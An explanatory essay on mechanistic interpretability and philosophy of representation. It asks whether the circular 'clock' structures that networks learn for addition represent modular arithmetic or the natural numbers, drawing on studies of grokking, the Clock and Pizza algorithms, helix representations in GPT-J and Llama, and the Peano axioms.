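# Whether a finite clock circuit represents modular arithmetic or the natural numbers

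## What does it mean to ask which arithmetic a network's states represent?

Neural networks can learn to add from examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute, have found that some of these networks give each number a position on a circle and add by turning around it. A point moving around a circle eventually returns to where it started, but counting up from 0 never returns to 0. This raises the question of what the positions on the circle stand for. Philosophers of mind have long argued over a general version of this question, which is what makes any physical state about one thing and not another.

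Two networks can give different answers to 60 + 70. The smaller one, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, answers 17. They trained it on addition modulo 113, in which counting goes up to 112 and then starts again at 0. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers 130. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 98.0% of them right. Inside each network, one pattern of activity goes with 60, another with 70 and a third with the result. Asking which arithmetic a network's states represent means asking what those patterns are about.

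### Two kinds of addition

The natural numbers start at 0, each is followed by another, and the sequence never returns to an earlier number. Mathematicians formalize this description as a short list of axioms. Adding 5 to 9 means taking five steps forward from 9, which leads to 14.

Modular arithmetic keeps the steps of counting but arranges the numbers in a loop. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) introduce the subject with this example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The length of the loop, here 12, is the modulus. To find the answer quickly, one can add as usual, divide by the modulus and keep the remainder, which mathematicians call the residue. The residue of 87 modulo 10 is 7, its last digit, and its residue modulo 2 is 1, because 87 is odd. Some familiar properties of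 numbers, such as their order, are lost on a loop. Although 14 is larger than 9, its place on the clock is 2 o'clock, which comes both before and after 9 o'clock.

Given 60 + 70, the small network outputs 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. It cannot output 130, because its only possible answers are the 113 numbers from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. Modular and ordinary addition agree on the 6,441 pairs whose sum is at most 112. They differ on the other 6,328, and there the trained network gives the modular answer.

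Llama's answers leave room for doubt about which arithmetic its states represent. The largest sum in the test was 99 + 99 = 198, so a machine that added modulo 199, or modulo 1,000, would give the same correct answers to all 10,000 questions as one that added natural numbers.

### When two systems match

Mathematicians have an exact term for systems that work alike. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of the things in one system with the things in another that preserves the operations. Two small tables show the idea. Here is addition modulo 3:

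| + | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

And here is what happens when someone turns a wheel by one angle and then by another, where a full turn of 360° counts as no turn:

| then | 0° | 120° | 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| **120°** | 120° | 240° | 0° |
| **240°** | 240° | 0° | 120° |

Replacing 0 with 0°, 1 with 120° and 2 with 240° throughout the first table produces the second. The same method works with 113 positions, which is why turning a circle can do modular addition. It fails for ordinary addition of 0, 1 and 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 and the circle has no fourth position. Pairing 1 with 240° and 2 with 120° also makes the tables match perfectly, so the tables alone do not determine whether 120° corresponds to 1 or to 2.

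### What a network holds when it holds a number

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The vector at a given layer is called the activation vector, or the network's internal state for that token. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

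The network that Nanda and colleagues built follows the same plan, with one layer and vectors of 128 numbers. It receives 60 as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the place the researchers assigned to 60, so the input does not encode the size of 60.

The arrangement that the network learns has size and shape. In the small network, the vectors for the 113 inputs trace out circles. In Llama and two other language models, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line together with four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalized helix. Each circle is a periodic component of the representation, and its period is the number of steps after which it repeats.

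Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Similarly, "the 60" may mean either a vector or a number. Here the vectors and the circles they form are vehicles, and their content is in dispute. A vehicle need not share the properties of its content. For example, the word "long" is short, and a circle of vectors might represent the natural numbers, which never repeat.

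### Reading a state and using it

To find out what a network's states represent, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property off those states. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained probes to recover a number's residue from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes reached 96 for residues modulo 2 and 85 for residues modulo 10 in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In an LSTM, an older type of network trained on the same text, the probes stayed at chance, although the LSTM's embeddings had the stronger period-10 signal. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved. Periodic patterns therefore arise easily, and recovering a residue with a simple probe is a stricter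 test.

Even a successful probe shows only what an observer can get out of a state. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes probing as giving an upper bound on the information that the model could use, and the model may use much less. If a network has a different state for each number from 0 to 999, an observer with a list of leap years can tell from the state whether the number was a leap year, but few people would conclude that the network represents leap years. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the same worry about Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue games of Othello, because a clever probe might reconstruct the board from information that the network never uses.

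Researchers test which internal states a network uses by changing them. In patching, they replace a state from one run with a state from another and see how the output changes. Kantamneni and Tegmark saved a model's state for the first number in one sum, inserted it while the model processed a sum with a different first number, and measured how far the scores moved toward the first sum's answer. In ablation, researchers remove or zero part of a state to see what fails. When Nanda and colleagues removed the handful of frequencies (in effect, circles) that their network seemed to rely on, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

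Patching can also overturn the natural guess that a model with modular answers must be using modular addition internally. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama can answer February, and it does represent the months in a ring. But when Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, patched the state that Llama forms on such questions into ordinary addition prompts, the output in over 60% of cases was the ordinary sum (here 8 + 6 = 14) or, oddly, that sum plus 100.

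These experiments matter to philosophers because most philosophers set stricter conditions for representation than engineers do. In machine learning, almost any internal encoding is called a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives stricter conditions that are sufficient together: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior toward the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behavior. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets because its owner uses it to navigate them.

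### Room for error

Something that represents can also misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses a person who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. This is a mistake only if the person's inner state means "dog". If the state means "dog or fox", because both animals cause it, the person has made no mistake. The disjunction problem is to explain why the state means "dog" rather than "dog or fox". Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that neither correlation nor similarity of structure is enough to solve it.

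The small network also has a disjunction problem. It gives the answer 17 to both 8 + 9 and 60 + 70. The state behind that answer may mean the natural number 17, in which case the network is right about the first sum and 113 too low on the second. It may mean "17 or 130", the only two totals its inputs can produce that equal 17 modulo 113. Or it may mean the residue 17 modulo 113, which both sums share, in which case the network is right about both. An answer of 40 to either sum would be wrong on all three readings.

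Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three criteria for a representation: it carries information, the system uses it, and it can misrepresent. Harding ties error to the task the system performs, which gives the small network's training some weight, because training rewarded 17 (130 − 113) as the answer when the sum was 130. Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation criterion. Accuracy and success can differ, since a driver who keeps to the highways does well with a map that is wrong about every other street, and a driver who holds a good map upside down gets lost. This is a fair objection to using error to test whether a state represents anything. It has less force when the dispute is over which of two contents a state has, because the two contents here differ in which answers would be mistakes.

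### Two questions about content

One question is whether, when a network puts 60 on its circles, the state as a whole represents the natural number 60, which has infinitely many successors, or a position in a finite cycle. The answer determines whether the small network adds correctly on all its inputs or gets nearly half of them wrong. It therefore also determines whether the network's near-perfect test score measures success at addition or at something that resembles addition for small totals.

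The answer also affects where one looks for the cause of an error. Llama gets some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues patched the states from such failures into addition prompts, the model produced the correct total (30, for that question) in 63% of interventions. If those states represent natural numbers, Llama added correctly and went wrong in a later step, when converting 30 into June.

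The other question is whether each part of a state represents something by itself. A state on the helix has components with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-2 component might represent whether the number is odd or even, and the period-10 component its last digit. Or the components might have content only together, as the letters in "cat" do. The "a" stands for no part of the animal, whereas the 8 in "87" stands for eighty by itself. A wrong value in the period-2 component would be a mistake about whether the number is odd if that component represents parity, but closer to a misspelling if it works like a letter. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that units digits repeat every 10 numbers and that information about evenness is useful to a model, which makes it tempting to say that the period-2 and period-10 components each have their own content. The period-5 component doesn't match any property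 with an everyday name.

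## How does a network add by turning circles?

A circle divided into 113 equal steps of about 3.19° can be used to add 60 and 70 modulo 113. The number 60 is at 191.2° and 70 is at 223.0°. Turning by both angles gives 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. The method doesn't need to subtract 113, because 414.2° and 54.2° are the same direction on the circle.

Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that their small transformer worked this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the method the Clock algorithm. The helix in language models builds on the same idea.

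### From angles to coordinates

A network computes with lists of numbers, so an angle has to appear in it as coordinates. On a circle of radius 1, the cosine of an angle is the horizontal coordinate and the sine is the vertical one. That puts 60 at (−0.98, −0.19) and 70 at (−0.73, −0.68). Adding these coordinates does not add the angles. It only gives a point in a direction between the two. Adding the angles takes two identities from school trigonometry:

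cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 60 and 70, the cosine is 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59 and the sine is 0.14 + 0.67 = 0.81. The point (0.59, 0.81) lies at 54.2°, the angle of 17. Beckmann and Queloz point out that computing the two new coordinates from the four known ones takes only multiplications and additions.

The network must then turn the point into an answer. It gives a score to each of the 113 candidates, and the score of a candidate c is the cosine of the angle between the computed point and c's own position:

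score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus, 113, and 2π is a full turn in radians. For now, k is 1. The score peaks at 1 when c is 17 and falls on either side. The network needs only a weighted sum of the point's two coordinates to compute the score, because the candidates' positions are fixed and the output weights can store them.

### Why one circle is not enough

With a single circle, the right answer, 17, scores only slightly higher than 16 and 18. Those candidates are each 3.19° away from it, so they score 0.998, the cosine of 3.19°, compared with 1 for 17. A little noise in the network could change the result.

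The network that Nanda and colleagues studied gets around this by using five circles at once, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The frequency sets how far each step turns. On the k = 14 circle, going from 0 to 1 is a turn of 14 × 3.19° = 44.6°, and counting through all 113 numbers goes around 14 times. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers land on the same spot, so each circle has the same 113 positions with the numbers in a different order.

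On the k = 14 circle, eight steps make 356.8°, almost a full turn, so 9 and 25 sit right next to 17 and each score 0.998. But on the k = 35 circle, 9 and 25 lie almost opposite 17 and score −0.99. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for 17, the right answer, and about 0 for 9 and 25. With all five circles weighted equally, 17 scores 5 and the next-highest answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6. Nanda and colleagues call this constructive interference, because the five waves all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. When they trained four more networks from different random starting points, each ended up with a different set of three or four frequencies.

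The same scheme also works for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned modular multiplication and scores its candidates with the same sum of cosines. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents, which is also how a slide rule works. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication agrees, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. A network that places each number at the angle of its exponent can therefore multiply by turning, so the turning alone doesn't show whether the network is adding or multiplying.

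### How closely the small network fits the description

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest, so a memorized table could not have produced its near-perfect test score. By about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorized the training sums but still failed on the others. The circles formed over the next 8,000 passes without visibly affecting the test score. Then the score rose sharply while the memorized answers faded, a late jump called grokking. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, because the clock circuit computes the sums with smaller weights than memorization needs.

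Evidence for the identities themselves comes from the network's neurons. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP), which passes the result through a bank of neurons. This network has 512 neurons, and each one outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The weights that lead from the neurons to the 113 scores lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, the neurons' combined activity was close to 44.6 · cos a · cos b − 43.6 · sin a · sin b, where a and b are the two angles. The two coefficients are equal in the identity, so this is a good match. Replacing the network's real scores with a weighted sum of five cosines slightly improved its test performance.

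Similar products appear in a different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. The generator's attention supplies the separate cosines and sines, and its feed-forward layer contains their products.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm behind modular addition in such networks. The evidence for the start and end of the computation is strong, but the middle step, which combines two angles into one, is more contested.

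### Averaging instead of multiplying

The identities require multiplying one input by another, which is hard for a network built from weighted sums. Attention can help because it multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues removed this dependence by holding the attention weights constant. Their networks still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, but used a different method, which the researchers call the Pizza algorithm.

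The pizza method averages the two points. On the 113-position circle, the average of 60 and 70 lies at 207.1°, and doubling that angle gives 414.2°, the angle of their sum, 17. The average of 8 and 9, which also add up to 17, lies at 27.1°, on the same line through the center but on the opposite side. The average of every pair with the same sum falls on that line, and the lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices. The network only has to identify the right line, regardless of which side of the center the average is on. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two neurons that set negative values to zero can together produce an absolute value.

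The method works poorly for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because they average to a point at or near the center, where all the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, since numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. A network with normal attention, which they classed as a clock, got 100% with three circles.

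Zhong and colleagues also found many networks with no clean circles. Of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task, about 34% passed their test for circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along lines or looping curves in three dimensions. They left the workings of those networks for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that clock and pizza networks hardly differ. They downloaded the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped its neurons by frequency and plotted the neurons' inputs for every sum. A clock should produce a circle, but the plot showed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, and was nearly identical to the plot for a pizza network. Statistics from hundreds of trained networks also supported their argument. They conclude that the pure clock is possible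 in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

This partly fits the earlier findings. Nanda and colleagues found their products in the neurons' outputs, after the cut at zero, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the inputs, before the cut. A layer can take averages as input and output something close to products. The accounts conflict over attention, because Nanda and colleagues believed that two of their network's four attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) already did some of the multiplying. Either way, the numbers start on circles and the final scores form a ring ordered by the modular sum, so "turning" describes the network's overall result better than its individual steps.

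### Narrowing down the answer

A second 2025 study, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues), offers a single description of all these circuits by comparing them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists below 91. The theorem guarantees exactly one such match because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 share no divisor greater than 1.

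The modulus 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to provide clues of this kind. The circles provide approximate clues instead. On the k = 14 circle, the numbers closest to 17 are 1, 9, 25 and 33. On the k = 35 circle, they are 46, 59, 88 and 101. Each circle narrows the answer to a neighborhood, and 17 is the only number in both. Mathematicians call a set of numbers with the same remainder a coset, so McCracken and colleagues call these neighborhoods approximate cosets and the whole scheme an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The scheme specifies how the clues combine but not how a network computes each one, so clock networks, pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks all fit it.

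McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's frequencies are random, the number of circles it needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the counts closely followed logarithmic curves, as predicted. With a modulus of 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, networks of every type tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders, but they often learned just one of these, and the rest were approximate. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses about n/2 frequencies for a modulus n, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or depth reduces this to a handful.

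With a prime modulus, each number has its own position on every circle, so no circle groups the numbers into classes such as odd and even. Some circles in language models do group numbers this way, because they have only a few positions.

### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three language models that learned addition from ordinary text: Llama-3.1-8B and the open models GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) and Pythia-6.9B (2023). Llama got 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, whose feed-forward layers are simpler than Llama's.

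The researchers first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and checked its early states for repeating patterns. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period of 2 disappeared when they included one more number in the analysis, though later tests showed that the model uses it. The states also had a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay roughly in a straight line, in order of size. The line broke off at 100, which suggests that the model arranges three-digit numbers differently.

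Kantamneni and Tegmark put the line and the circles into one formula. The state for a number a is approximately C · B(a), where B(a) is this list of nine values:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

C is a table of weights, the same for every number, that maps the nine values to the thousands of entries in the state. For 87, the linear term is 87. The period-2 component is at 180°, as for every odd number. The period-5 component is at 144°, two steps of 72°, and the period-10 component is at 252°, seven steps of 36°. The period-100 component is at 313.2°. With one circle, this formula would describe an ordinary helix, like a spring. The same principle applies to four circles sharing one line, although the resulting shape can't be drawn.

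### Testing the helix by patching

To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark varied their patching experiment. They inserted the state that the formula predicts for a, instead of the state saved from a sum a + b, into a sum with a different first number. If the formula captures the parts of the state that the model uses for addition, the score for a + b should rise about as much as it would with the saved state.

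For comparison, they inserted three other reconstructions. One used the circles without the line. Another used a polynomial, with a, a² and so on up to a⁹ in place of the waves. The third came from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and it kept the top nine. These are GPT-J's results on addition, averaged over 100 pairs of sums at the layer where each reconstruction worked best:

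| State inserted for the first number | Rise in the score of a + b |
|---|---|
| Full saved state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles alone | 6.83 |
| PCA | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect. It did better than PCA with the same number of dimensions, even though PCA uses the directions with the most variation. The helix also did well on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out when fitting it, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect. Erasing the helix's directions from the state hurt addition about as much as erasing the whole state.

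Removing the line reduces the 7.21 by only 0.38, but this may understate the role of size. The period-100 circle takes a hundred numbers to come around once, so between 0 and 99 it also carries information about size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circle's sine component overlaps with the line, so a fit without the line can make up for some of the loss. The table still shows that GPT-J relies mostly on periodic components.

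### From two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and Kantamneni and Tegmark divide its work on a prompt such as "60+70=" into four stages:

1. The model forms a helix for 60 at the first number's token and a helix for 70 at the second's.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The feed-forward layers from 14 to 18, with some help from attention, combine them into a helix for 130.
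4. The feed-forward layers from 19 to 27, along with a few late attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

In the third stage, the line should go from 60 and 70 to 130. On the period-100 circle, 60 is at 216° and 70 is at 252°. These add to 468°, which is 108° after subtracting a full turn, the position of 30. All four circles put 130 and 30 in the same place, so the network has to distinguish them using the line or some further component, such as the period of 200 that appears in some neurons' effects on the scores.

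The evidence for the stages comes from patching one part of the model at a time. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for about 84% of the heads' total effect, and 11 of those 20 mainly carried the helices of the two inputs. To separate the third stage from the fourth, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much each feed-forward layer affected the final scores directly and how much it did so through later layers. Layers 14 to 18 acted mostly through later layers, and a helix for the sum described their output increasingly well with each layer. From layer 19 on, the direct effects grew. Similarly, neurons in the earlier layers responded mainly to the two inputs, and those in the later layers to their sum. At some layers, the nine-value helix for the sum captured the state at the equals sign better than 27 principal components did.

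### Limits of the helix account

The helix is not all there is to GPT-J's numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on other tasks, the helix beat PCA on subtracting 23 (7.05 against 6.16) and on finding the remainder after division by 2. It fell behind on the other three:

| Task | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
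| Solving x − a = 0 for x | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The states must therefore contain something else that these tasks draw on. For integer division, even the polynomial did as well as the helix.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. The three models in the study treat every number up to at least 361 as a single token. Google's Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it needs extra steps to combine them. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch, whether periodic structure appeared depended on how the numbers were split into tokens.

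The biggest gap in the evidence is at the third stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that two helices go into the middle layers of GPT-J and a helix for the sum comes out. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate the multiplication those identities require. The model may use another method, since pizza networks combine two angles into one differently. In one test, addition along the line alone performed poorly, which suggests why the model would use circles but doesn't show the steps.

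The account is also weaker for Llama, the most accurate of the three models at addition. Its states for the input numbers fit the helix well, but at the equals sign the helix for the sum had less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark guessed that the cause was Llama's gated feed-forward layers. Each neuron in a gated layer multiplies two weighted sums of the state, an operation that ordinary neurons have to approximate.

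Feucht and colleagues have since found that in layer 18 of Llama, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that feed-forward layer to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, two more periods than the helix formula has. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow in the plane of that group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer. For 18 + 4, posed as a question about hours, the period-10 arrow points to 2, the last digit of 22.

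Some of these neurons show how gating can combine two inputs. On questions about hours, one neuron's first weighted sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold. On plain sums such as 18 + 4, however, both weighted sums in each of the 28 neurons depend on both numbers. Multiplying these sums produces the terms that the angle-addition identities need, such as cos a · cos b, but also unwanted terms such as cos a · cos a, which the rest of the network would have to cancel or work despite.

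## Which number systems can a finite circuit match?

The networks described so far have a limited number of states for numbers. The clock has 113 positions, and GPT-J has single tokens only for the numbers from 0 to 361. There are infinitely many natural numbers, so neither network can match all of them one to one. The way a finite system differs from the natural numbers depends on how it handles its largest number.

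### Counting without end

The German mathematician Richard Dedekind was the first to formulate the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They usually carry the name of Giuseppe Peano, who credited Dedekind in a footnote, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out. The axioms describe counting in terms of 0 and the successor of a number, which is the number that comes next. Three of them matter most here:

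- Every number has a successor.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- 0 is not the successor of any number.

No finite set meets all three conditions. Suppose each of a set's n members has a successor in the set, and no two members share a successor. Then the n successors fill the whole set, so one of them is 0, which breaks the remaining condition.

Every finite system therefore breaks at least one condition. For a system with the numbers from 0 to 112, there are three simple options for what comes after 112:

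| What follows 112 | Condition that fails | 60 + 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a loop) | 0 is not a successor | 17 |
| Nothing (a stop) | Every number has a successor | No answer |
| 112 again (a stuck counter) | Different numbers have different successors | 112 |

The clock loops back to its start, while a ruler ends at its last mark. A stuck counter stays at its last number, so 111 and 112 both have 112 as their successor. Computers have both loops and stuck counters. An ordinary 8-bit counter holds the numbers from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 returns it to 0. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it down.

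A system can also count normally for a while and then enter a loop. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, describe one in which "nine" and "nineteen" share the successor "ten", so "ten" stands for 10, 20, 30 and so on.

Some children come up with number systems that loop by themselves. The same paper quotes a 1991 interview with a six-year-old who believed that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but insisted that there wasn't.

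### What induction adds

The natural numbers are not the only system that meets the three conditions. If we add two extra objects, A and B, to the natural numbers and make each the successor of the other, all three conditions still hold, but counting from 0 never reaches A or B.

A further axiom, induction, excludes A and B. It states that if 0 has some property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. Being reachable by counting from 0 is such a property. Zero has it, and so does the successor of any number that has it, so by induction every number must have it. A and B can't be reached this way, so they can't belong to the system. This argument requires induction to cover every property. If induction covers only the properties that formulas of a standard logical language can express, some systems with extra numbers beyond all the ordinary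 ones still satisfy the axioms.

Induction doesn't require infinitely many numbers. The loop of 113 positions satisfies it, because counting from 0 reaches every position. In fact, the loop satisfies nearly everything that logicians usually demand of arithmetic. Keller (2005), in *Number Theory in Logic*, lists seven axioms, which include two rules for addition:

x + 0 = x

x + (the successor of y) = the successor of (x + y)

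These rules reduce addition to counting. Adding 2 to 111 means taking two steps from 111, which leads to 113 in the natural numbers, 0 in the loop and 112 in the stuck counter. The loop satisfies six of the seven axioms, including those for addition, multiplication and induction, and fails only the axiom that 0 is not a successor. The stuck counter also satisfies six, provided its products stop at 112 too, and fails only the axiom that different numbers have different successors.

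Rips and colleagues used a similar point against a popular account of how children learn numbers. On this account, a child first learns what "one", "two" and "three" mean. The child then notices that each new word in the counting list stands for one more object than the last, and uses this insight to learn the rest of the numbers. Rips and colleagues objected that a child who later learned a looping number system could have had the same insight.

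The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence replied that the insight does exclude loops when stated precisely, as "the next word refers to one more than n". But "one more" also has a definite meaning in a loop. On a 12-hour clock, 1 o'clock is one more than 12 o'clock. Rips and colleagues concluded that a learner needs separate constraints requiring a unique starting point, no loops and no extra elements, none of which a rule for taking the next step supplies.

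### Which position on the clock is 1?

The clock matches addition modulo 113 exactly, but in more than one way, like the wheel with three positions. Suppose we relabel every residue by multiplying it by 14 and taking the remainder after division by 113. Then 60 becomes 49, 70 becomes 76, and their sum, 17, becomes 12. The new labels still add correctly, because 49 + 76 = 125, which leaves a remainder of 12. This works for every pair, since 14a + 14b = 14(a + b).

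If every label is multiplied by the same number from 1 to 112, modulo 113, no two residues get the same new label, because 113 is prime. Each of these 112 multipliers gives a labeling that preserves the addition table. Only 0 keeps its label in all of them, because it is the only position that gives itself when added to itself.

The clock network contains a physical version of this relabelling. Its k = 14 circle puts 60 where a plain circle would have 49. It puts 105 one step (3.19°) from 0, where a plain circle would have 1, because 14 × 105 = 1,470, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113. Someone who could see only this circle and the additions on it would have no reason to call that position 105 rather than 1.

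McCracken and colleagues used relabelling to compare three neurons, one each from a clock network, a pizza network and a plain feed-forward network, all trained on addition modulo 59. After they renumbered the inputs so that each neuron's frequency became 1, the three neurons responded in much the same way.

When the number of positions isn't prime, fewer multipliers work. On a 12-hour clock, doubling gives 0 and 6 the same label, and only multiplying by 1, 5, 7 or 11 keeps all the labels different. On the helix's period-10 circle, only 1, 3, 7 and 9 work.

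The natural numbers can't be relabelled in this way. Apart from 0, 1 is the only number that isn't the sum of two smaller numbers, so addition alone identifies it. The rest follow, since 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1, and so on. On the clock, 1 is the sum of 60 and 54, and every other position is also a sum of two non-zero positions, so addition doesn't distinguish 1 from the other non-zero positions.

A second operation would remove the freedom to choose labels. If the network also had to multiply modulo 113, the label 1 would have to go to the only non-zero position that gives itself when multiplied by itself. Having to output the next number would also fix where the label 1 goes. But the small network only adds. Its inputs and outputs tie each position to a number the researchers chose, though philosophers disagree about whether such ties settle what the positions represent.

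### One cycle for adding and multiplying

The network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* multiplies by adding exponents, as in the earlier example modulo 7. Huu Danh Nguyen, the paper's author, trained it to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. The powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3¹¹¹ leave each of these numbers as a remainder exactly once when divided by 113, and then the remainders repeat. Each number therefore has its own exponent from 0 to 111, called its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112.

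A cycle of 112 positions exactly matches both addition modulo 112, on the residues from 0 to 111, and multiplication modulo 113, on the residues from 1 to 112. Each step adds 1 in the first system and multiplies by 3 in the second. The position 13 steps from the start is 13 in the first system and 6 in the second, because 3¹³ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 113.

The choice of labels also affects what researchers find inside a network. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had searched for waves with the numbers in their usual order and found every frequency present, with no clear pattern. This suggested that networks multiply by some messier method. Nguyen got the same result in the usual order, but when he sorted the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. In that order, 496 of the network's 512 neurons had more than 85% of their signal at a single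 frequency, compared with none in the usual order. He found the same mechanism for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of the networks he trained on the prime 113 from different random starting points.

On a cycle of 112, a frequency of 56 makes each step a half turn, so the circle has only two positions, one for even exponents and one for odd. These positions separate even numbers from odd ones if the cycle represents addition modulo 112, and squares from non-squares if it represents multiplication modulo 113. For instance, 2 has the even exponent 12 and is a square modulo 113, because 51 × 51 = 2,601, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 113. The number 3 has exponent 1 and is not a square.

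### Why the helix needs more than its circles

The numbers 30 and 130 have the same position on each of the helix's four circles because the circles together determine only a number's remainder after division by 100. The period-100 circle alone determines that remainder, and the other three add no information because their periods divide 100 evenly.

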